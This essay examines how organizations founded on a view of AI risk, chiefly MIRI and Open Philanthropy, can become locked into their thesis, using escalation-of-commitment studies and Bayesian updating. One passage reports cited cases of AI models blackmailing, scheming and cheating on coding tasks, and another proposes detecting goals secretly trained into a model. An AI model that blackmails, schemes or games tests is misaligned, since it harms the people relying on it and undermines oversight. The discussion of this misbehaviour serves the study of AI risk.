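# Safeguards Against Fixed Beliefs in Organizations Built on a Level of AI Risk

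## Organizations built on a claim about AI risk, and how the claim becomes fixed

Some organizations that work on artificial intelligence were founded on a view of how dangerous it is. A few expect advanced AI to kill everyone and campaign to stop it. Others think the danger is small or that ordinary engineering can handle it, and they build, fund or defend the technology on that basis. Both are risk-premised organizations, meaning that their mission and funding depend on AI risk being at a particular level, high or low. Such an organization's thesis is its central claim about the size of that risk. The thesis usually comes with a plan and with expected dates for when the dangerous or useful systems will arrive. Together, the thesis, dates and plan make up the organization's position.

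An organization built on a thesis about AI risk attracts staff and donors and stakes reputations on that thesis. Eventually so much may depend on the thesis that evidence that should change it no longer does, a state called thesis lock-in. Some organizations try to prevent lock-in with safeguards, which are standing measures to keep the thesis open to revision. These include public statements of what would change their minds, forecasts registered in advance, internal red teams (staff whose job is to attack the organization's own reasoning), commissioned critiques, and sunset clauses, which end a programme on a set date unless someone renews it. Judging whether these safeguards work requires an account of how lock-in develops and a way to tell it apart from simply being right.

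### One organization at each end

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, places AI risk at the high end of the range. MIRI (2025) describes its goal as helping humanity make sensible decisions about smarter-than-human AI. Its president Nate Soares and co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI (2024) therefore wants the major powers to impose a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI development. In a footnote, MIRI adds that never building superintelligence would be tragic, and that humanity should build it once people know how to do so safely. So the thesis is conditional, and better understanding of AI could in principle soften it.

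Clear examples are harder to find among organizations that consider AI risk low, because a company that thinks AI is safe has little need to found itself on that claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in many AI companies, comes fairly close. In a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, its co-founder Marc Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error and argued that companies should be free to build AI as fast as they can. The firm also invests outside AI and would survive a change of mind, so it fits the definition more loosely than MIRI does. But a moratorium on AI development would reduce the value of its holdings, so its business depends partly on the risk being low.

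### How a thesis becomes fixed

The claim starts to become fixed through hiring. When MIRI was building its communications team in 2024, it looked for people who write very well, who can keep to valid arguments, and who are "aligned with MIRI's perspective". It wanted all three in its first few hires, and hoped that later it could hire good writers and teach them the perspective. This is reasonable, since people who doubt a message are poor at campaigning for it. But each such hire also makes it less likely that someone on the team will find contrary evidence persuasive. Performance reviews are unlikely to correct this, because raters tend to over-rate the employees they hired, according to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*. An AI company can get a similar result without asking about anyone's views, because people who think its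 product might end the world will mostly not apply.

Dependence on funders can also fix an organization's claim about AI risk. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025, with a median projection of $8 million for 2026, and it ran its first fundraiser in six years to bring its reserves up to two years of spending. It did not know how many past funders would still support it after it moved from technical research to public advocacy. Changing its thesis, and not just its plan, would presumably have lost it more of them. Replying to a sceptical reader beneath the appeal, one MIRI employee explained that MIRI seeks donors who will pay for varied experiments, many of which will fail, so long as all of them aim to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. Such donors let an organization change its plan but not its thesis. Reserves reduce this pressure, because an organization with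 two years of money in the bank can afford to disappoint its funders for a while. At organizations built on the claim that AI risk is low, investors have a similar influence to donors, because the price they paid for their shares assumes that no government will halt the work.

Leaders then state the claim in public. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is more or less its thesis, reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI does not expect to earn anything from the book, so royalties give it no reason to cling to the thesis, but its reputation might. MIRI turned down advice to speak more diplomatically, reasoning that candour would preserve its name as a group of "straight shooters" even where it lost invitations in the short run. A reputation for candour could in theory make it easier to admit an error, but experiments on how people judge those who change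 course are less encouraging.

*Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants. Onlookers rated decision makers who stuck with a failing course as more trustworthy than those who gave it up, and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust was justified, as those who had persisted returned 15% more money than those who had changed course. People were also as likely to persist in private as in public, possibly because they had already absorbed how others would judge them. If that carries over to organizations, letting leaders reconsider their organization's thesis about AI risk in private is less likely to help.

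The last step is the interpretation of ambiguous evidence. In the comments on MIRI's 2024 strategy post, where one reader called its thesis unfalsifiable, others argued over what chatbots show. One thought it significant that language models are helpful and mostly do what users want, because MIRI's older thought experiments had suggested that such obedience would be hard to get. Another held that ChatGPT counts against a prediction about superintelligence only if it is a good guide to how superintelligent systems will be designed. Both readings are defensible. An AI company can likewise treat a model's misbehavior in a test as a warning about its successors or as a bug to fix in the next version. When the evidence allows two readings, staff who were hired for their outlook and are paid by people who share it will tend to choose the one that leaves the thesis intact, even if everyone is honest.

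### What the escalation experiments support

Psychologists call the habit of backing a choice while it goes badly escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, reported in Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. About half of them chose which of two divisions should receive an extra $10 million for research and development; the rest learned that another officer had made that choice. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division either recovered while the other declined or did the reverse, and could split a further $20 million between the two however they liked. Bad results appeared to strengthen students' commitment to their own choices. Among students who had made the first choice themselves, those who saw bad results put 64.8% of the new money into the division they had chosen,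 compared with 46.0% for those who saw good results, according to Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*.

Later studies have not supported that finding. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the exercise with advertising and product-design budgets. In five of their seven comparisons the failing division got the smaller share, and in the other two the difference was in the direction Staw found but was not statistically significant. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave Staw's case to 365 Polish speakers, who put more money into the division that was doing better, regardless of who had first chosen it.

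The most informative replication is *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered online study with 400 people. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants put into the division chosen first.

| | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| Good results since | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
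| Bad results since | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People gave more to a choice they had made themselves, whether the news about it was good or bad. The effect is moderate (a standardized difference of 0.41, where 0.5 counts by convention as medium). But they also cut their support when the news was bad, by at least as much as people who had inherited the choice. Dhanda and colleagues found no sign of the interaction behind Staw's result, in which people commit the most when they are responsible for a choice and it fails.

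The popular claim that failure deepens commitment therefore has weak support. The experiments still suggest that people who made a decision start out more attached to it than strangers do, then respond to evidence much as strangers do, though even this initial difference did not appear in the Polish sample. If it holds for an organization built on a claim about AI risk, founders will believe the claim more firmly than outsiders looking at the same facts, but evidence can still change their minds. The experiments isolate only one cause of lock-in. Their subjects were students dividing imaginary money for a quarter of an hour, without the influences that look stronger, such as a salary, colleagues or a bestselling book that depends on the claim.

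Armstrong and colleagues also object that Staw's students never had enough information to work out which division was the better investment. A case could be made for either, so the experiment did not show that persisting was a mistake.

### Lock-in and justified persistence

An organization that has held the same thesis for twenty years may be locked into it, but the thesis may also be right, or the evidence so far may be too weak to change a reasonable person's mind very much. Constancy alone doesn't show which explanation is correct, and this applies to the optimists as much as to MIRI.

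Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference precise. It is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. An organization that holds a thesis at 90% gives it odds of 9 to 1. If it then observes something three times as likely when the thesis is false, the likelihood ratio is 1/3 and the new odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Outsiders might not notice this large change, because an organization that fears extinction will probably want the same moratorium at 75% as at 90%. A second independent observation of the same strength would lower its confidence to 50%, and a third to 25%.

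An organization's belief becomes fixed through the likelihood ratio, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Someone has to judge it, usually an employee. Suppose an organization is 90% confident in its thesis and receives five independent observations, each three times likelier if the thesis is false. Its confidence should fall below 4%. If its staff explain away each observation almost entirely and assign it a ratio of 0.9 instead of 1/3, confidence falls only to 84%, and they feel open-minded because they have updated five times. The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent. Five well-behaved chatbots built in much the same way are not five separate pieces of evidence, and a defender of the thesis that AI risk is high can fairly say so.

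People who disagree about the probabilities can still check whether an organization updates its beliefs consistently. If an observation would raise confidence in a thesis, failing to make that observation has to lower it. Suppose an organization is 90% confident in its thesis, and thinks a serious AI accident this year is 60% likely if the thesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. An accident should raise its confidence to about 95%, and a year without one should lower it to about 84%. An organization breaks this rule if it grows more worried after every accident but no less worried after every quiet year, or if it takes each quiet year as proof of safety and each accident as a one-off.

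### A test for a real change of mind

Organizations don't publish their likelihood ratios, so outsiders have to judge whether a safeguard works from what happened. Four questions are enough to judge most cases, and they are the same whether an organization holds that AI risk is high or low.

1. What moved: the thesis, the dates or the plan? MIRI's turn from technical research to public warning was a change of plan. A safeguard that only ever moves plans may be useful, but it has not shown that it can keep a thesis open.
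2. Did the safeguard come before the change? A list of reasons published after a reversal is an explanation, and anyone can write one.
3. Do the organization's own people credit the safeguard? Their word is weak evidence, because it is flattering to have been persuaded by one's own red team, but their silence or denial counts for more.
4. Is there a rival explanation? Funders leave, founders retire, governments change, and a new model can alter everyone's opinion in the same month, including that of organizations with no safeguard at all.

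A change that meets all four criteria is good evidence that the safeguard works. It is harder to judge a safeguard that has never led to a change, because the organization may not yet have had a reason to make one.

A safeguard needs four things to produce a change. The organization must name in advance a condition, an observation that it says would change its position. Someone must watch for that condition. An adjudicator, either a person or a panel, must decide whether it has been met. If it has, a consequence must follow.

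*Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) is a field study of commercial loans at a bank that tried to stop its lenders from putting more money into bad loans, either by monitoring the lenders more closely or by changing the decision maker. Both measures reduced this escalation, but some lenders resisted downgrading a borrower's risk when the bank intervened, and then committed more to that borrower. The bank had a condition, monitoring and a consequence, but the people with the most to lose from the consequence also helped judge the condition, which can undermine the other safeguards. The same arrangement is usual in small nonprofits and large companies.

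The obvious remedy is to hand the judgement to someone else, and the evidence for it is middling. Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for giving different people responsibility for the first decision and for later ones. The evidence for holding decision makers accountable looks weaker. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a public catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to replicate the best-known experiment on accountability as a remedy for escalation of commitment, which it records as a failure.

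On a Georgetown University page, the psychologist Charles Dorison describes work with Ariella Kristal, published in 2024, on how leaders can abandon a failing project and keep the trust of the people who backed it. They suggest that leaders publicly pledge in advance to change course if some concrete event occurs, so that changing course keeps a promise. An organization built on a claim about AI risk would have trouble finding such an event. A company can pledge to close a factory if sales fall below a stated figure, but MIRI would have to name an event, short of superintelligence itself, that would be much more likely if superintelligence were safe to build. The optimists would have to name one that would be much more likely if it were dangerous.

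## Changes of position made without any formal safeguard

Organizations have changed position on AI risk without any formal safeguard prompting them. These changes are the baseline for judging the safeguards. If organizations rewrite their plans every few years anyway, a rewrite that follows a red team's report is weak evidence that the red team caused it. MIRI has the longest documented history of such changes, and its original position was the opposite of its current one.

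### MIRI's one change of thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that the founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. MIRI was therefore first built on the belief that AI risk was low. When Yudkowsky looked into how to give such a system good aims, he decided that the assumption was completely wrong. Around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's goals match human values.

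Documents from the period make the turn look less abrupt. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute stated on its tax filings from 2000 to 2006 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" meant benevolent. In April 2001 it released an early version of a long technical work on how to do that. The abstract of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* already raises the question of whether a mind more capable than a human one would be helpful or hostile. So within a year of the founding he was treating benevolence as something engineers would have to design, while still wanting to build AI quickly. By his later account, he had added this work as a contingency plan for an outcome he thought unlikely, which let him back away from his old view without admitting it was mistaken.

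In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes how, in late 2002, he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and admitted what they would have done if anyone had managed to build them. For six years, he writes, "I hadn't been updating." He had built up unspoken doubts in that time and faced them all at once. He attributes the delay partly to the field's respect for researchers who had code or claimed to need only money to start writing it, while those who said they were not ready lost standing. Yudkowsky thinks he flinched mostly because he had absorbed the same attitude. He had also built careful arguments for continuing at full speed, and although he accepted in principle that the project could go fatally wrong, the possibility had never felt real to him.

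This is a first-hand account of thesis lock-in. Yudkowsky had not named beforehand a condition for changing his mind and had no adjudicator. He credits the change to a better technical understanding of optimization, the process of searching for outcomes that meet a goal. The account has the usual weakness of a conversion story, since he wrote it six years later and it shows him catching his own error. But in a mailing-list message two years after the event, Yudkowsky (2004) already called himself mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences, so he did not invent the change of mind later, though he may have tidied up the story.

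The change was also easy to make at that point. The institute had been accepting donations only since April 2001, and it existed to pursue the ideas of the person who changed his mind. The new thesis gave it at least as much reason to exist as the old one, because it could now work on the danger. An organization that stops believing AI is deadly, by contrast, may have to close.

### MIRI's later changes of plan

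MIRI has changed its plan about every three to seven years since then without weakening its thesis. Between about 2006 and 2012 it mostly tried to build communities concerned with existential risk and with better reasoning. In 2013 it began Agent Foundations, mathematical research on the problems that underlie alignment. Bourgon describes both changes but does not say what prompted them.

According to the history on MIRI's website, its leaders grew more worried in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, after watching the funding and progress of AI projects. They added an engineering-heavy line of research. It aimed to find foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align, and that did not depend on gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small corrections by which current systems learn.

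In December 2019 MIRI still felt that it was making "steady progress" on this project, though it was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. One reason was that the work was advancing too slowly given how soon he thought general AI might come. He did not know whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was at fault.

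MIRI wrote off its main project without a stopping rule that required it to, and few research organizations do so this plainly. Some staff left and others stayed to try to rescue the work, while the leadership, which had no replacement plan yet, began looking for one. This was easier because MIRI had received $4.38 million that year from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and roughly $2 million from others. It skipped its winter fundraiser to wait until it had firmer plans to offer donors.

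After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most alignment proposals and expected that whatever they tried next would look unlike what was popular elsewhere. This is partly reasonable, because when able people fail at a problem, that is some evidence that the problem is hard, which should if anything slightly raise confidence in the thesis. But the failure was also evidence about MIRI's judgement of which approaches are promising, and its low opinion of rival approaches rested on that judgement. If the theory was at fault, which Soares left open, MIRI had a reason to trust its assessment of other people's work a little less. In its published account, MIRI drew only the first lesson. A reader commenting under Bourgon's update made a related complaint, that MIRI was too attached to its own concepts and was concluding from them that further effort was doomed. The reader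 compared this to late nineteenth-century physicists, who were so committed to absolute rest that they spent decades looking for the ether.

The change of 2023 is the best explained. MIRI made policy and communications its priorities ahead of research, with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon gives three developments as reasons:

- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, which made it more plausible to them that dangerous systems need few further advances in algorithms.
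- The public and policymakers responded more reasonably than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most visited page for a week.
- Respected people started to talk about extinction. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made public statements, the heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence warning, and at a Senate forum Chuck Schumer opened by asking the participants for their probability of doom.

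Bourgon adds that until recently MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution than in an international agreement, because the obstacles to an agreement were so obvious. It then lost some of its hope for a technical solution and became more hopeful about an agreement. One staff member recorded her dissent in a footnote. In a poll that autumn, most MIRI researchers estimated how long general AI would take to arrive. The median was nine years and the mean was 14.6, raised by one researcher's estimate of 52 years.

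In 2023 MIRI's plan changed substantially, and some staff shortened their timelines. Bourgon also writes that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year before. This is the only clear step toward lower alarm in MIRI's own account, and it concerns how governments might behave. MIRI did not change its estimate of what superintelligence would do if someone built it.

MIRI has kept to this plan. In 2025 it published a draft international agreement and its leaders' book. In 2026 it started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and compiled Chinese statements on AI governance to show that China is willing to talk. The change of plan may have cost MIRI donations. Its fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised just over $1.8 million against a target of $6 million, and the total was well short even if a $1.6 million matching grant is added. But MIRI itself called the target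 ambitious, so the shortfall doesn't show that donors objected to the new work.

Bourgon's principle is that MIRI shouldn't have much fixed content built into it, and that if a belief or strategy people associate with it turns out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it. MIRI has followed this principle with strategies. But he defines the organization as people who care about humanity's future and "share a loose set of intuitions about the challenges" of smarter-than-human AI. Those intuitions are close to being MIRI's thesis about AI risk, so his principle protects them from revision more than it exposes them to it.

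### Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, was never built on a claim about AI. It has also funded work on farm animal welfare, immigration policy and pandemics. Holden Karnofsky, one of its leaders, was sceptical about AI risk for years before becoming an advocate for work on it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, describes this change of mind and calls it a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on the subject. He gives the details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

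Karnofsky first encountered the argument about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He found it interesting and could not refute it, but he held back because hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He inferred that the experts had a strong counterargument and weren't bothering to state it. By 2012, when he published a long critique of MIRI, he thought he knew what that counterargument was. MIRI seemed to assume that advanced AI would be an agent pursuing goals in the world, and Karnofsky thought people could build it as a tool instead.

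The prediction that followed from that inference turned out to be wrong. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI and got the impression that the field was mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious. Few seemed to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made much the same case as MIRI. Karnofsky had read an advance copy quickly and would have "strongly predicted" that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that aligning an AI's values was a real problem. Karnofsky didn't see any AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the matter for him.

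In terms of Bayes' rule, he revised a likelihood ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he first gave the argument about AI risk odds of 1 to 9, or 10%, after counting the experts' silence as three times likelier if the argument was bad than if it was good. Once he decided that the experts were silent because nobody had thought about the question, their silence was about as likely in both cases. That changed the ratio to 1 and tripled the odds to 1 to 3, or 25%, though he had learned nothing new about AI itself.

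He also learned new things about AI. The excitement around deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, persuaded him that agents might be easier to build than tools, and that people might find it very hard to see how such systems reach their decisions. During 2015 he revised his view of how soon transformative AI might come, so his views on the risk, the timing and the plan had all changed.

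Karnofsky himself raises one of the rival explanations for his changes of mind, which is that his social circle had changed. He was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had close ties to the effective altruism community, a network of people trying to do the most good. That community had introduced Karnofsky to the argument. He considers this a real but fairly minor factor. A subtler problem is that two of his changes supported each other. He came to trust the community more because it had seen the importance of AI risk early, and he took the arguments about AI risk more seriously because he had come to trust the community. Each step is sensible, but in taking both he may have counted some of the same evidence twice. Karnofsky acknowledges that his changes of mind drove one another, and he wasn't certain that he had been right to make them.

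No safeguard was involved. The nearest thing to one was his public question in June 2014 about whether so few people were working on AI risk because others were justifiably confident that nobody needed to act yet, or because they were neglecting something useful. He said he leaned toward the second explanation, but he didn't name an observation that would settle the question, and he judged the answer himself. He could act on it because Open Philanthropy deliberately gives a few individuals great weight in choosing its causes. This makes it easy for an organization to change its mind when one of those people does, but hard when none of them will. Changing position this way also becomes harder once a funder has hired staff and backed dozens of grantees on the strength of a thesis, as Open Philanthropy has since done for AI, because one person's second thoughts threaten many more jobs than they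 would have in 2014.

### A comparison from climate science

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the global temperature record. He thought that badly placed weather stations, urban heat and the way researchers selected and adjusted their data might have produced some or all of the reported warming. In 2010 he helped start Berkeley Earth to redo the analysis, partly with money from a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist known for funding opponents of climate policy. In 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, which matched the findings of established groups. The following year Muller wrote in the *New York Times* that he was a converted sceptic and that humans were almost entirely the cause of the warming.

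Muller began closer to the established view than some accounts of his conversion suggest, because he had objected to particular methods more than to the idea of warming. Still, unlike Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, he could test each of his doubts with a calculation. If cities were inflating the warming trend, the trend would shrink when his team left them out, and it didn't. Other groups had already published numbers he could compare with his own, so he did not need to decide afterwards what counted as a surprise. Karnofsky had to judge the mood of a profession, and Yudkowsky had only his own designs to reconsider. People who disagree about superintelligence have no comparable measurements, which is one reason that a safeguard for their organizations has to do more than tell them to look at the data.

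### Which way the changes run

The table leaves out MIRI's changes of 2006 and 2013, for which Bourgon gives no trigger.

| Case | Year | What moved | Stated trigger | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI (as the Singularity Institute) | 2002–03 | Thesis and plan | Founder re-examined his own AI designs | Toward alarm |
| MIRI | 2017 | Dates and plan | Funding and progress of AI projects | Toward alarm |
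| MIRI | 2020 | Plan | Its research was too slow for the time it thought remained | Toward alarm |
| MIRI | 2023 | Plan, and dates for some staff | New language models; a receptive public | Mixed: nearer dates, more hope of government action |
| Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy | 2013–16 | Thesis, dates and plan | Reception of *Superintelligence*; the 2015 conference | Toward alarm |
| Berkeley Earth | 2010–12 | View of the temperature record | Its own reanalysis | Toward alarm |

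Almost all the changes in the table are toward greater alarm. It is hard to find a published account by an organization that once thought AI extremely dangerous and came to think it safe. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its expected dates later, but a later date is compatible with the same thesis.

The table may be lopsided because the evidence pointed mostly one way. AI did advance faster than many people expected after 2012, and anyone who took that seriously had reason to expect very capable systems sooner. But that progress is weaker evidence about whether such systems would be dangerous, which is the question the thesis answers. The cases are also not independent. Karnofsky was responding to arguments that MIRI had been making for years, and MIRI in 2023 was responding partly to the same kind of shift in expert opinion that had moved him.

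Among people who start out sceptical, dramatic changes of mind also tend to be toward alarm. If someone updates consistently, the average of all the beliefs they might hold later has to equal the one they hold now. So if they think there's a 10% chance that AI is extremely dangerous, the chance that they will ever reach 50% is at most one in five. Suppose that, of five such sceptics with well-calibrated beliefs, one rises to 50% and four fall to nearly zero, which keeps the average at 10%. The one who rises has a dramatic change to write about, while the other four have only gone from thinking that AI is probably fine to thinking that it is almost certainly fine, and people rarely publish essays about that.

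By the same reasoning, we would expect organizations that begin at 90% to make their dramatic changes toward reassurance. But at most one in five of them would ever fall as far as 50%. Even if five such organizations each had that maximum chance and judged independently, there would still be about a one in three chance that none ever fell that far. Not many more than five organizations have a thesis that high, so the lack of a famous reversal among them is only slight evidence of lock-in.

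Incentives probably hide some reversals as well. A researcher at an organization like MIRI who concludes that the danger is small would naturally resign, and the organization's thesis stays the same, or even hardens, because it has lost a doubter. If the doubter is the founder, the organization may wind down quietly, citing money or tiredness. Founders who become more alarmed, by contrast, can keep their staff, as Yudkowsky did, and Karnofsky's change brought him closer to people he had come to regard as his natural peers. At an AI company, employees who become alarmed tend to leave, and the company goes on without them. A fair count of reversals would therefore have to include the people who left and what they had come to believe, but organizations on both sides have little reason to collect that information.

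## Public statements of what would change an organization's mind

The easiest safeguard is for an organization to publish, before the evidence arrives, what it would have to see to change its position. That way, it decides what will count against its position before it knows whom the evidence will embarrass.

A usable statement has five parts:

- An observable event. "Evidence that alignment is easy" does not qualify, because people who disagree about alignment will also disagree about whether they have seen any.
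- A threshold, which says how much of the event is enough.
- A date. Without one, an organization can go on waiting for something that should have happened by now.
- An adjudicator who will not lose a job or a reputation if the answer is yes.
- A promised response, which names what will move (the thesis, the dates or the plan) and roughly how far.

The condition consists of an event, a threshold and a date. An organization that leaves out any of the five parts keeps a way to avoid the change later, and each of the four statements below leaves out several.

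### Four published statements

MIRI comes closest to stating what would change its mind in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one with stranger drives that happen to line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. Because both kinds would behave well most of the time, Yudkowsky and Soares look at edge cases, which worry them. Their examples include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailing and scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

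If worrying edge cases raise MIRI's confidence that AIs have alien drives, a lack of them has to lower it. But Yudkowsky and Soares do not say there how rare the cases would have to become, by when, or what MIRI would do about it. They also discount much of the possible good news in advance. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. When a reader asks about an experiment suggesting that good behaviors correlate, they answer that even if an AI had a concept of goodness worth pursuing, nobody knows how to grow an AI that robustly pursues it. Each answer is defensible, but together they leave very little about a chatbot's conduct that a company could show MIRI as evidence against its view.

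*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was trained to steer toward?* argues that what matters is which mechanisms produce an AI's nice behavior and what those mechanisms would make a superintelligence pursue. An event that would change MIRI's mind should therefore concern mechanisms. As a hypothetical example, MIRI could promise to publish a lower probability of catastrophe if, by the end of 2028, outside researchers can identify goals secretly trained into a frontier model in nine blind trials out of ten, with three named judges checking the result. MIRI might fairly object that a planted goal is easier to find than one that developed by itself, and it could then say what it would accept instead.

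The campaign group PauseAI wants a worldwide pause on training the most powerful models. PauseAI (2024) proposes that governments should allow general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 only if someone can guarantee their safety, and that an international agency should approve training runs. It counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or will probably exceed GPT-4's abilities. These thresholds determine which models the pause covers, but the proposal doesn't define what counts as a guarantee. In *Mitigating pause failures*, the group says that development should resume "when building provably safe AI becomes possible", and that stating this clearly reduces the danger of a pause that never ends. Meeting that condition would change PauseAI's plan without showing that its thesis had been wrong.

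Anthropic is an AI company founded by people who left OpenAI, on the premise that AI may be very dangerous. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it sets out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the optimistic scenario existing techniques are already largely sufficient, and in the pessimistic one nobody can make very capable AI safe. If the evidence pointed to the pessimistic scenario, Anthropic says it would try to prove this and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions could prevent dangerous AI. In a slightly better scenario, the response could include halting AI progress while safety research catches up. The promised response is clear, and expensive for a company that sells AI, but Anthropic does not name the event that would trigger it. It warns that signs of a bad scenario may be sudden and hard to spot, and says it will act as though it might be in one until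 it has sufficient evidence otherwise. It does not say what evidence would be sufficient, and presumably Anthropic would judge.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the risk is much lower. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that societies can manage its dangers by fairly ordinary means. The best-known opposing view is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years and, in one ending, kills humanity. In late 2025, people from both camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that strong AGI, roughly an AI that matches the best people across cognitive work, would not be a normal technology if someone developed and deployed it in the near future.

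Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore accepted an event that would count against their thesis. However, no one has been named to judge whether it has happened, and by the time it did, their readers would hardly need to be told. The joint text may be more useful for ruling out some kinds of evidence. Both sides expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, so neither can present a record score as evidence against the other.

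| Statement | Event | Threshold | Date | Adjudicator | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's book resources | Implied: edge cases stop looking alien | None | None | None | None |
| PauseAI | Safe AI becomes provably possible | None for the proof | None | A proposed agency | Training resumes; thesis stays |
| Anthropic's *Core Views* | Unspecified evidence that safety is out of reach | None | None | Anthropic, by implication | Sound the alarm |
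| *Common Ground* | Strong AGI | A rough definition | "Near future" | None | Concede that AI is not a normal technology |

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, published numerical thresholds and attached prizes to them. Few others have done so, perhaps because organizations prefer to keep their options open, or because for some theses there may be no specific event that would change their minds.

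### The dispute over falsifiability

Mechanize is a start-up that builds training environments for AI models and hopes eventually to automate most work. Its founders, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, think MIRI has no event to name. Their argument has four premises:

1. A prediction about superintelligence is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidential support.
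2. MIRI's theory makes no testable predictions about the systems that come before superintelligence, so it cannot earn that support.
3. The evidence that does exist fits the opposite view better.
4. Whenever new evidence has seemed to challenge the theory, Yudkowsky and Soares have said that the two were always compatible.

They conclude that nobody should put much confidence in extinction on this basis.

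Some readers reject the demand for evidence. When a supporter reposted Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because there are good reasons to expect the relevant behaviors only in very capable systems. Reasoning alone can change what a person should believe, as it does in mathematics, but an argument about trained networks relies on premises about how training works, and those premises concern systems that exist now. Barnett and colleagues also say it would be unreasonable to require an actual unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They ask only for a theory that makes checkable predictions about the systems that come before it.

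Yudkowsky answers that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly have decayed within the hour. A human player can't predict the moves of a strong chess program, yet can be sure of losing to it. Barnett has replied that this reverses the usual pattern in forecasting, and others have supported him with examples. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky beforehand, and a climate forecast for 2100 normally comes with one for 2040.

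The atom and the chess program have predictable endpoints, but people became confident about them by watching earlier endpoints. Physicists know the half-life because they have counted many decays, and chess players expect to lose because they have lost many games. No one has observed a series of superintelligences. Yudkowsky is right that one can be confident about an endpoint without knowing the path, but that confidence needs a basis. He bases his on general arguments about optimization and on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having children, yet humans use contraception. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution works only through a small genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts every connection in a network, so a developer should have much more control over the result. A commenter on the repost objected that in practice developers adjust all those connections through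 one simple loss function (the score that training is meant to improve), which would easily fit in a genome.

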